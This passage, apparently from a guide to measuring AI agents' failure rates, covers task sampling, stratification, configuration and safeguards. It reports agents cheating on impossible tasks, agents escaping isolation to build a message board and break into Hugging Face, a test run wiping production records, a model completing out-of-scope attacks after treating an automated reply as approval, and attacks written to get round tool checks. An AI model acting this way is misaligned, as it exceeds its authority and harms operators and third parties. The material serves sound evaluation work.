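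Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks and tens of thousands of runs. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval for d lay entirely above 1, so there was no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the earlier release, the intervals lay entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.54), which means that two successes on a task were about as rare as one success on a task 23% longer. Under a constant hazard, the longer task would have had to be 100% longer.

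The evidence does not justify concluding that the hazard rises. In the later release, Zhao could compare runs from different batches for only five of the ten strongest models, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. The calculations also assume that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR did not use difficulty or results to choose which tasks to rerun, and that runs of the same task are independent given its difficulty. If runs share some other cause of success or failure, d comes out too low and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao says that these assumptions cannot be verified from the data, and did not adjust the intervals for the large number of comparisons.

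The value of d is also hard to interpret, because METR's data contain short and long tasks but never the same task at two lengths. Inferring the hazard within a task therefore requires assuming that a 20-minute task behaves like the first 20 minutes of a longer one. A d below 1 may instead mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for the agent. Zhao suggests running agents on tasks and on shortened versions of the same tasks, which would show whether d reflects the hazard within a task or differences between tasks.

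The claim that agents become more reliable as a task goes on lacks support, and the claim that they become less reliable has only weak support. I have no basis for a stronger guess.

Unlike METR's data, the coding agent's log shows the same task at every call from the first to the 50th, but the operator still needs repeated runs of each task. Suppose 99% of the agent's tasks carry no risk to production data and 1% carry a hazard of 1 in 100 per call. The average hazard on the first call is 1 in 10,000, as before, and the cumulative incidence over 50 calls is 0.12%, close to the 0.14% for uniform tasks. By the last call the pooled hazard has fallen to about 1 in 17,000, because the risky runs have ended sooner. An operator might conclude that long runs are safer and raise the call budget, even though a customer with one of the risky tasks faces a 12% chance of losing data.

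One run per task is enough to estimate the average risk over 50 calls, whichever of these descriptions is true. A second run of the same task helps to distinguish them. If an alteration happened in the first run, the chance of another in the second run is 12% under the mixture and 0.14% if all tasks are alike. The plan for the coding agent therefore includes several runs of each task, each from a fresh copy of the database. The log records the task and batch of each run.

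## Choosing the task distribution

A failure rate is an average over tasks. If a share w₁ of tasks fails at rate p₁, a share w₂ at rate p₂ and so on, the overall rate is

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where the shares add up to 1. The rates depend on the agent and its environment, and the shares depend on what people ask the agent to do. In the invented figures for the coding agent, an alteration happened in 0.14% of runs on solvable tasks and 0.32% of runs on impossible ones. An operator whose customers set 10% impossible tasks therefore faces a risk of 0.16% per run, and one whose customers set 50% faces 0.23%, with the same agent.

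The plan has to name the population of tasks, for example "all tasks that customers gave the agent in September 2026 while it could write to production data", and state the rule for drawing test tasks from it. The evaluator draws these tasks from a list, which statisticians call a sampling frame. A task that is not on the list cannot enter the test, however many runs the evaluator does.

A program may fail rarely when people use its popular functions and often when they use the neglected ones, so its failure rate means little without a description of how people use it. In 1993 John Musa, a software reliability engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out such a description, called an "operational profile". It lists the distinct things users do with a system and the probability of each. Testers choose test cases at random according to those probabilities, and the failure rate in testing then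 estimates the failure rate in use. Conventional programs have a fixed set of functions to list, but customers can ask a coding agent for anything, so its evaluator has to sort requests into kinds and estimate how common each kind is.

### Reweighting a lopsided test set

Suppose that an AI system fails 0.01% of the time on 99% of real tasks, and 2% of the time on the other 1%, which change the structure of a live database. Its true failure rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.03%. An evaluator who fills half the test set with each kind of task will measure a rate of 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 2%, or about 1%, which is about 34 times the true rate.

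Splitting the test set in half was still a reasonable choice. If the evaluator had drawn 20,000 runs in proportion to real use, only 200 would have involved the risky tasks, with about four failures among them. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the evaluator can expect about 200 failures on the risky tasks and learn much more about them. The mistake was to average over all the runs as if customers also set half of each. To repair it, the evaluator calculates the rate within each kind of task, or stratum, and multiplies it by that stratum's share of real use:

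| Stratum | Runs | Expected failures | Rate | Share of real use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 99% | 0.0099% |
| Structural changes | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1% | 0.0200% |
| Total | 20,000 | 201 | | 100% | 0.0299% |

The task shares need to be in the same unit as the failure rate. In the earlier example, the agent made 13.9 calls per run on solvable tasks and 31.7 on impossible ones. If 10% of runs are on impossible tasks, those runs account for 20% of the calls, so an evaluator who averages hazards per call has to give impossible tasks a weight of 20%.

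Reweighting also assumes that the test tasks in each stratum resemble the real ones. If the evaluator picked the trickiest structural changes because they made interesting tests, the 2% is too high, and multiplying it by the correct share doesn't fix that.

Often nobody knows what share of use each stratum makes up. If the operator knows only that structural changes make up between 0.1% and 5% of use, the overall failure rate lies between 0.012% and 0.11%, a ninefold range. The evaluator might narrow this range by spending a week reading logs, but not by running another million tests. Until then, the evaluator should publish the range and the rate for each stratum, so that customers who know their own shares can calculate their own overall rate.

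Leaving a kind of task out of the test set causes more trouble. Suppose that 0.5% of real tasks ask the agent to clear out old accounts, that these fail at 10%, and that the test set contains none of them. The true overall failure rate is now 0.08%, but the evaluator still reports 0.03% because they have no measured rate for the missing tasks. If they can at least tell from the log that 0.5% of tasks fit none of the tested kinds, they can calculate limits. The overall rate would be 0.03% if the untested tasks never failed and 0.53%, almost 18 times the estimate, if they always did.

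Incident files can help to find such gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In one, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. A test of the detector would have recorded an ordinary false alarm, because the harm came from the school having no human check before police responded. In another, a teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Such harm can occur without any single reply crossing a safety threshold, so a test set of single replies can't represent it. Like other incident counts, these can't supply the shares for the task distribution.

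### Tasks from logged use

Logs of real use are the only usual source of test tasks that also records how common each kind of task is. If the operator draws tasks at random from last month's log and recreates them faithfully, the failure rate in the test estimates the failure rate over last month's use.

Logged tasks are hard to recreate. To rerun a request such as "tidy up the customer table", the evaluator needs the table, the code and the permissions as they were when the customer made it. The log also describes past customers using a past version of the agent. People stop asking for things that an agent does badly and start again when it improves, so the task profile needs a date and regular updates.

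*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a benchmark can differ from the log of requests it was built from. The team started with 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests, and the team kept the 250 largest groups. A language model read 100 requests from each group, judged 233 of the groups coherent and wrote a typical scenario for each of those. Developers then built environments around the scenarios, with files, emails and simulated applications, and reviewers discarded the weaker results. The finished benchmark has 100 tasks.

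Twelve models attempted the tasks through five harnesses, which are the software that lets a model read files and take actions. The team left out one combination of model and harness. The remaining combinations attempted the tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 runs. In 15.7% of the runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

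Assistants did something unsafe in about one task in six. The tasks come from 10 million everyday requests, but because of how they were selected, this can't be taken as the failure rate for everyday requests. The team kept only the largest groups of requests, which excluded uncommon ones that may include the dangerous ones. Reviewers also considered difficulty, with the help of trial runs by two models, so the selected tasks may be harder or easier than the original requests. Users had been asked not to disclose private information, which probably reduced the number of requests that involved any.

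Equal weighting is also a problem, because each task counts for one hundredth of the average whether its group held 5% of the requests or 0.01%. On one task, 79.5% of the runs failed a single criterion, which required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Nobody outside the project can tell how much that task should count, because the team withheld both the log and its aggregate statistics to protect privacy. Publishing only each group's share of the requests would have let other researchers reweight the result, although the uncommon requests would still be missing.

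ShellBench is better suited to comparing models on the same tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 9.4%. Koc and colleagues put the 95% interval for the difference at 6.4 to 16.1 percentage points. They calculated it by resampling tasks, since many runs of one task provide less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. The interval accounts for chance variation in which 100 tasks the process produced, but not for the process producing the wrong mix of tasks. If each model is safer on a different kind of task, a different mix could reverse their ranking.

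### Tasks from experts and from attackers

An operator launching a new product has no usage log, and even a long log may contain only a few of the rare tasks that matter most. Experts can write the missing tasks. If a database engineer writes 200 tasks, the failure rate describes those 200, and applying it to customers' tasks relies on the engineer's judgement. The rate is most useful when the engineer writes tasks to fit a description of one stratum, because the evaluator can then weight the rate by that stratum's share of customers' tasks, estimated from another source.

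GPT-5's 54% cheating rate on ImpossibleBench was measured on tasks whose tests contradict their specifications. To turn it into a rate for programming in general, someone would have to find out how often real tests contradict real specifications.

In an adversarial search, testers look for tasks on which the agent fails and keep only those. The failure rate on the resulting collection can therefore come close to 100%, however safe the agent is. A searcher who tries 100,000 prompts and finds 50 that make the agent delete data has learned that 50 such prompts exist. If the searcher fixed the method and budget beforehand and logged every attempt, dividing 50 by 100,000 would give a failure rate, but only for that searcher's attempts. That rate is useful if the operator expects attackers to work in the same way. Open-ended red-teaming does not provide even this rate, because testers follow up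 whatever looks promising instead of keeping to a fixed method.

The results of an adversarial search also depend on what the searchers consider an attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents, of which 199 met its criteria for closer study. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those attacks used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. Another 72 incidents had caused harm in actual use. Only 2 of them involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker.

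The press chose many of the 72 cases, so the proportions don't apply to agents in general. But they support the earlier objection that InjecAgent's test cases all require an attacker.

Deliberately searching for failures can also change the measured failure rate a great deal. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents offline and added checks on what the agent's tools could do, such as lists of permitted actions. Across five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions with these checks (3.6%). When the team wrote variants intended to get round the checks, harm occurred in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). The variants covered fewer incidents than the original tests, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but an operator who expects attackers to adapt would still be wrong to plan around the 3.6% rate.

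### Tasks rebuilt from incidents

ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues' system, rebuilds incidents from reports. Language-model agents from several vendors read each report, identify the cause it gives and build an offline copy of the situation. They also build a matched control, a second copy that lacks only that cause. After each session, ordinary code checks the files, databases and sent messages to determine whether harm occurred, because agents' own accounts of what they did are unreliable.

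In the copy of the Replit incident, a user asks the agent to fix a search function during a code freeze. The project's tests recreate a table in a database that the live site also uses, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. The models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

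The team built 108 such replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each version. Depending on the model, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions and in at most 1% of the control sessions. Since the two versions should differ only in the hazard, the difference between them estimates the hazard's effect:

effect = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

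This is good evidence of cause, much better than a news report can offer. However, in seven replications, every control differed from the incident version in other ways besides the hazard. Only 32 of the 108 replications reached statistical significance over the five models, partly because each model had so few sessions.

The frequency of harm in real use depends on one more quantity, the share q of real tasks that contain the hazard:

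R = q × P(harm | hazard present) + (1 − q) × P(harm | hazard removed)

ROGUE-AI includes the hazard in every incident session, so its results can't be used to estimate q, the fraction of customer tasks that contain the hazard. The original incident shows that q is above zero but gives little other information about it. The overall failure rate depends heavily on q. If the model fails on half of the tasks whose tests run against the production database, those failures add 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate when one customer task in 100 is of this kind, but only 0.0005 points when one in 100,000 is.

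The other term is also uncertain. None of the 15 control sessions showed harm, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be up to about 20%. Fifteen sessions are enough to show a large effect, but far too few for an operator who cares about harm in a few runs in 10,000.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%), but this headline result is even further from a failure rate. A replication counted as reproduced if harm occurred in at least one incident session. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 replications. For the other 51, the team looked for whatever had prevented the harm and tried again. Older or weaker models reproduced it in 23 of these without changes to the replication. Another 16 were reproduced in later rounds, for example after the builders gave the agent more turns or restored a detail of the product. The remaining 12 were never reproduced.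 This is a fair way to test whether a reported mechanism can work, particularly because the controls received the same changes, but retrying until harm appears pushes the percentage up.

The choice of incidents also strongly affects the averages. Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, and first picked the one or two best-documented incidents from each. The largest class contained 27 incidents and 14 classes contained only one, so the selection favours variety over frequency. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, and none did in 51. A different selection of incidents could therefore have changed the average harm rates of 18% to 33% more than a different choice among these models.

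Rates for single incidents are even less reliable, because reports leave out much of what the agent saw and the builders have to fill the gaps. As a check, another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. Harm occurred at almost the same overall rate, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new versions and 11 of 33 with the old. But the new and old versions gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11 incidents.

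For the coding agent, the Replit replication provides a ready-made test task with its control. It also identifies a stratum that the evaluator might have overlooked, projects whose test settings point to a production database. The operator can estimate this stratum's share separately by searching customers' projects for such settings.

### Impossible tasks as a stratum

Besides leading to more calls per run, an impossible task may give the agent more reason to look for a way round the rules. Evidence for this comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board on an internal server, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's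 technical report on the incident, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Bouke turns these counts into a ratio. If the agents discussed D tasks in all, they discussed 0.93D of the 198 never-solved tasks and 0.07D of the other 700. Dividing one proportion by the other removes D:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

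A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved. If D were 100, for example, the agents would have discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks and 7 of the 700 solved ones. One formula in Bouke's paper has 0.97 where it should have 0.07, but the final calculation is right.

The ratio compares tasks, so it is not a ratio of hazards per run or per call. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and they may well have worked longer on the tasks they could not solve. Some of the 47 would then reflect longer exposure. The calculation also assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, since ExploitGym says only that a fraction of the tasks may be impossible.

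Even with these reservations, the counts show the risk of leaving such tasks out. If someone had removed the 198 tasks from ExploitGym as probably broken, and the agents had discussed the other 700 exactly as they did, the share of tasks that came up on the board would have been 11 times lower. Removing them makes sense in a test of skill, because a task that no model solves doesn't help to rank the models, but in a test of safety it removes the tasks on which most of the trouble started.

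Some real tasks are impossible, even if nobody meant them to be. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations make it hard to guarantee that every problem in its training runs has an intended solution. A customer's task may depend on a file that a colleague has deleted or a password that has expired.

To get impossible tasks for an evaluation, starting with a solvable task, removing something it needs and keeping both versions is safer than using tasks that no model has solved. Which tasks are unsolved depends on which models have tried them, and changes when a better model arrives. Bouke describes a benchmark, FeasiGen, that makes tasks impossible by removing a tool. On 1,036 such tasks, nine models failed to stop in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. This kind of test gives the failure rate on impossible tasks. To estimate what share of an agent's tasks are impossible, an engineer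 can take a random sample of logged tasks and check whether the agent could have completed each one with the permissions it had.

### A frame for the coding agent

The plan for the coding agent defines its population as last month's customer tasks in which the agent could write to production data. Tasks without that access add no exposure, so the evaluator leaves them out. With invented shares, the strata could look like this:

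| Stratum | Share of the population | Source of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible within the agent's authority | 3% | Logged cases, and solvable tasks with a file or permission removed |
| Tests run against the production database | 1% | Logged cases and the rebuilt Replit incident |
| Changes to the structure of a live database | 2% | Logged cases, topped up by a database engineer |
| All other tasks | 94% | Random draw from the log |

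Each task belongs to the first row that fits, so that none counts twice. The evaluator draws the logged tasks with a random number generator and records the seed so that others can repeat the draw. A task that the evaluator can't rebuild stays on the list as untested, and its share goes into the upper and lower limits on the failure rate. Replacing it with a more convenient task would change the population without anyone noticing.

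The evaluator calculates the failure rate in each stratum with and without the tasks that did not come from the log, since tasks made by removing files or invented by engineers may differ from what customers run into. The evaluator leaves attacks out of the average because nobody knows what share of tasks will contain one, and reports them separately, with the method used to search for them and the number of attempts.

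## Fixing the model version, compute budget, access mode and safeguards

A failure rate belongs to one configuration on one task distribution. A configuration is everything apart from the task that the evaluator can set and that may affect a run: the model version, the compute budget, the access mode and the safeguards. The version covers the checkpoint (one saved state of the model's weights), the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every task) and the scaffold (the software that lets the model act). A model's name alone does not determine its failure rate, although people usually attach rates to names. The same model may request confirmation before deleting a table in one product and delete it without confirmation in another, because the two products give it different instructions, tools and permissions.

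If the configuration changes halfway through an evaluation, the result estimates an average of two failure rates. Suppose the coding agent has a 0.14% chance of altering production data in each of the first 500 runs and, after an unannounced update, a 0.42% chance in each of the next 500. The pooled rate is 0.28%, which is too high for the old agent and too low for the new one.

The evaluator would be unlikely to detect the update from the alterations alone, because the expected number is only 0.7 in the first batch and 2.1 in the second. Changes in common events are easier to detect. If the share of completed tasks fell from 69% to 60% between the same two batches, the drop would be about three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. The evaluator should therefore track completions, calls per run and tokens per call by date, even if only alterations count towards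 the rate.

### Model version, system prompt and scaffold

Vendors often serve a model under an alias, a fixed name that they can point at a new checkpoint at any time. If the vendor also offers a dated snapshot, the plan should name the snapshot. The first version of the office-work study, Xu and Wu's *Test-time reasoning effort and unauthorized tool use in language-model agents* (2026), used aliases. Within each job, Xu and Wu also finished all the low-effort runs before starting the maximum-effort ones, so an update in between would have looked like an effect of effort. They collected all the data in three days, which makes an update less likely. Running the two effort levels in random order would have spread the effect of any update over both.

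Evaluations sometimes collect responses from the wrong model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) discarded 2,000 records that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another 66 whose stored prompt belonged to a different question. Evaluators can catch such errors only if they log the model identifier returned with each response and the exact prompt sent.

Gringras's study is the largest test so far of whether the scaffold changes measured safety. It put six models from early 2026 through four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and the refusal of harmless or harmful requests. Each model answered the same questions in four ways:

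- directly, with no scaffold;
- through ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result;
- with a critic, a second copy of the model that reviews the first answer for safety and accuracy;
- through map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a last call combines them.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and main analysis before collecting data, and analysed 60,112 responses. The pooled share of safe answers was 75.9% without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic fell within 2 percentage points, the margin Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

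Much of that drop probably comes from lost information. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split a question, the calls handling the parts rarely included the answer options. In a test on 200 questions, Gringras restored the options. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

The pooled figures also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the overall share of independent answers by only 0.4 points, but the share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Someone who had tested only Llama 4 would have recommended map-reduce, even though it made Opus 4.6 worse.

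Prompt wording alone can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how insistently the prompts told the model to look for bias. The mildest wording changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than 4 points for every model. The most insistent wording lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2, mainly because the models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the text contained the answer. An operator who adds a stern paragraph to a system prompt has created a new configuration, and the failure rate measured before the change may no longer apply.

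A change in scoring method can look like a change in the configuration, even though scoring is not part of it. An earlier version of Gringras's paper detected refusals with a list of keywords, although the registered plan called for a language model as judge. When Gringras compared the two methods on five exploratory findings, only one was similar under both. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points under a scaffold when scored with keywords, but rose by 3.6 when scored by the judge. The share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% with keywords to 4.4% with the judge. Scaffolded models reason at length, and keyword matching can misclassify that reasoning as partial compliance.

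Even how unreadable answers are handled can reverse a result. On the multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if Gringras left them out. The map-reduce result was more consistent, with a significant drop in all 18 versions of the main analysis.

None of these percentages can be applied to the coding agent. The benchmarks are quizzes, the ReAct scaffold had only a calculator, a notepad and a text search, and Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Excluding Opus reduces the map-reduce drop to 5.6 points. But if a scaffold can shift quiz answers by this much, and in opposite directions for different models, an operator has no good reason to assume that a rate will stay the same when the scaffold changes.

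### Compute budget

Besides the limit of 50 tool calls, the plan has to fix the rest of the coding agent's budget: how many tokens the model may produce, how many times it may restart a task, and its reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much they reason before acting. A larger budget gives an agent more opportunities to cause harm, as the formula for cumulative incidence showed, and can also make it more capable. When UK AISI tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the models were still completing more steps as the token budget grew towards 100 million, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have understated what they could do.

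An unintended limit is recognisable because many runs or replies stop at the same length. Gringras registered a cap of 2,048 tokens for scaffolded replies, but a configuration error set it at 1,024. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras later excluded, 519 had reached the cap.

For the coding agent, it would be risky to discard runs that use up their budget and replace them with new ones, because the runs that reach the 50th call have had the most opportunities to fail. Xu and Wu did replace such runs, and they reran two jobs with a limit of 32 rounds after too many runs had used up the original 20. Their result stands because the 132 runs they left out contained no forbidden calls either.

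The plan already has to specify whether the agent can see how many calls remain. Bouke found that 90 of 102 agent evaluations did not report whether the agent knew its budget.

Two results on reasoning effort seem to contradict each other. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board. Bouke estimates from a graph in OpenAI's incident report that participation was about zero at the three lowest of seven effort settings and rose steadily to about 7% at the highest. Xu and Wu designed a study to test the effect of reasoning effort. Maximum effort multiplied the median number of reasoning tokens by about five, but the agents made no forbidden call in 840 runs at either level. For each version of a job, Xu and Wu could put an upper limit on any change in the violation rate of 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

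Bouke proposes a way to reconcile the findings using the competing-hazards model. ExploitGym contained tasks that no model had ever solved, so the chance of authorised completion, s, was close to zero, and the environment let out-of-scope actions through, so b was above zero. In the office jobs, Bouke argues, the tasks were feasible and the software blocked the forbidden tools, so b was zero and nobody would have observed a violation however often the agents tried to use them.

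This is an interpretation, since neither source tested it, and the half about blocked tools does not fit Xu and Wu's account. They say that no enforcement layer was present and that the agents never sent a forbidden call, accepted or rejected. Blocking would have hidden the effects of forbidden calls but left the attempts in the log. Bouke also notes that agents checked the scoring rules more often at maximum effort (79% of runs instead of 39% in one condition) and treats this as a sign of hidden attempts. But the agents were allowed to use the tool for checking the rules.

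The half about feasibility is more plausible, though the office jobs were not fully feasible either, because the instructions demanded a score of 100% and honest work could reach only 80% to 90%. But the agents had an approved way to set aside the items they could not complete, and thinking longer may just help an agent use it more reliably. When a task is unsolvable and has no obvious way out, thinking longer gives the agent more time to find a forbidden one.

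There are also more ordinary explanations. The office agents had at most 32 rounds, whereas the ExploitGym agents worked for much longer and became more likely to join the board the longer they worked. If OpenAI used high effort on harder tasks, part of the rise to 7% would be due to the tasks. The temptation in the office jobs arrived in time in only 30 runs. Even if the true rate in those runs were 7%, there would be an 11% chance of seeing no violations, so the two results may not conflict.

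A direct test would pair each solvable task with an impossible copy and run both at low and maximum effort, leaving the forbidden route open and logging every attempt to use it. If Bouke is right about feasibility, higher effort should raise the rate of these attempts mainly on the impossible copies. Until someone runs this test, an operator should not assume either that a rate measured at low effort holds at high effort or that it changes.

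### Access mode

The access mode determines what the agent can reach, and someone with the model's weights can retrain it to ignore its instructions. The plan should list the tools, credentials and network connections the agent has at the start of each run, and the evaluator should check that list against the running system, because set-up errors are common.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI misconfigured Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, and so let the models start with more access to internal systems than it had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. The 100% success rate therefore applies to attackers who already have this access, and the rate may be much lower for attackers who start outside the network. AISI disclosed the error and plans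 to test both starting positions separately.

Smaller differences also go unnoticed. In Xu and Wu's study, the vendor's service added an image-generation tool to every request, in addition to the seven tools the agents were supposed to have, though no agent used it. Gringras reached Gemini 3 Pro through three services and could not read 3.0% of its multiple-choice answers from one service, compared with 0.6% from each of the other two. If unreadable answers count as unsafe, the same model looks less safe through the first service. To find such errors, the evaluator can compare results by access route and look for runs in which the agent skipped a step that should have been necessary.

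### Rates with safeguards on and off

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a simulation with the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, and published the results in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

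If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, but larger numbers would also fit. With 48 runs, zero attacks by GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to 6%, so the test could not show that GPT-5.5 was safer than Sol.

The 29.2% is how often this version completes such an attack in this simulation when no classifier blocks it. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but the figure does not measure how well they work, so we cannot use it alone to estimate how often the released product would complete an attack. If the safeguards stopped 90% of the attacks, 2.9% of runs would still contain one, and if they stopped 99.9%, only 0.03% would. AISI's main reservation about the figure is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved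 differently as a result.

The rate also depends on parts of the set-up that few people would call safeguards. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The two older models never asked, so a different reply could not have changed their rates. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI clarified in the instructions that only the listed local systems were in scope.

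Other tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks and 73 for Sol. If Sol faced the same number of tasks, the rates are about 1 in 1,600 for Astra and 1 in 740 for Sol. Astra looks more than four times as dangerous as Sol in AISI's test and about half as dangerous in the simulation. Both results can be right, because the tasks, configurations and events all differ. The simulation is closer to the coding agent's case, since one of Astra's flags concerned a bypassed safeguard on a production system, but it still doesn't give a rate of altered data.

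### The strongest configuration or the one that users get

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do give it a large compute budget, good tools and no classifiers. A vendor can switch a classifier off by mistake, and an attacker may learn to get past it, so a test with the classifier on may show only that the classifier worked at the time of the test. Even a test without classifiers may underestimate what the model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its Zero Energy results as showing minimum capabilities.

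Another reason to test without safeguards is that it takes fewer runs to observe enough events. At a rate of 29.2%, an evaluator expects ten events in about 34 runs. If safeguards stopped all but one attack in a thousand, ten events would take about 34,000 runs.

But an operator deciding whether to ship the coding agent needs to know the rate its customers will face, and a test without safeguards doesn't measure it. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point about Zero Energy. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

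Safeguards should usually lower the failure rate, but this has to be checked before the rate without them is treated as an upper limit. In Gringras's study, the critic that was meant to catch biased answers lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose text contained the answer. Similarly, the coding agent may look for another route if a deletion is blocked. A strong configuration can also be safer than a weak one if the more capable agent finishes sooner or recognises that a task is impossible.

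The coding agent's headline failure rate should come from the configuration that customers get. A smaller set of runs on the same tasks, without safeguards, then shows how much the operator relies on them. If the agent alters data in 0.1% of runs with safeguards and 5% without, one faulty permission setting could raise the risk fiftyfold. The two rates should be reported separately because their average would describe neither configuration.

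### The coding agent's configuration

With these choices, the plan's entries could look like this:

| Item | What the plan fixes | Sign of a silent change |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated snapshot, with the same sampling settings as in production | A different model identifier in the responses, or a shift in the completion rate |
| System prompt and scaffold | The current production release, with a digital fingerprint of every file | A fingerprint that no longer matches |
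| Compute budget | 50 tool calls, one attempt per task, production's token limits and default reasoning effort; the agent does not see how many calls remain | Runs that pile up at another number, or a jump in tokens per call |
| Access mode | The customer interface and tools, with write access to a fresh copy of the production database | An extra tool or credential, or a skipped login |
| Safeguards, main runs | The permissions, approval prompts and monitoring that customers have | A sudden fall in blocked calls |
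| Safeguards, second set | All of these off, on a copy that accepts every command | Any blocked call |

The budget row applies if the product does not show customers' agents how many calls remain. If the product does show this number, the test should show it too.

The plan also needs a script that answers each approval prompt with a clear yes or no, in the same proportions as customers did for similar requests in the log. After a yes, the change is authorised and does not count as an event. A reply like the one Astra received would leave room for dispute about whether the agent had permission.

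If customers can choose the reasoning effort, testing at the default setting gives the failure rate only for those who keep the default. The operator can test each popular setting and weight the rates by use, as it does for kinds of task, provided that it also knows which tasks people run at each setting. For example, if customers save maximum effort for their hardest problems, most of the impossible tasks may be run at that setting.

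To catch changes during the evaluation, the evaluator runs the tasks in random order, mixing runs with and without safeguards, and repeats a fixed set of 20 harmless tasks every day. If the vendor withdraws the snapshot partway through, the evaluator treats runs on its replacement as a separate sample with its own failure rate, unless the plan already has a rule for covering later versions.

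## Writing the severity rule and checking the graders

After fixing the tasks and configuration, the evaluator needs a severity rule to turn runs into counts. Different rules can produce very different results from the same runs, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon from a curve that relates the agent's chance of success on a software task to the time skilled people needed to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks. Fitting the curve requires a verdict of success or failure on every run.

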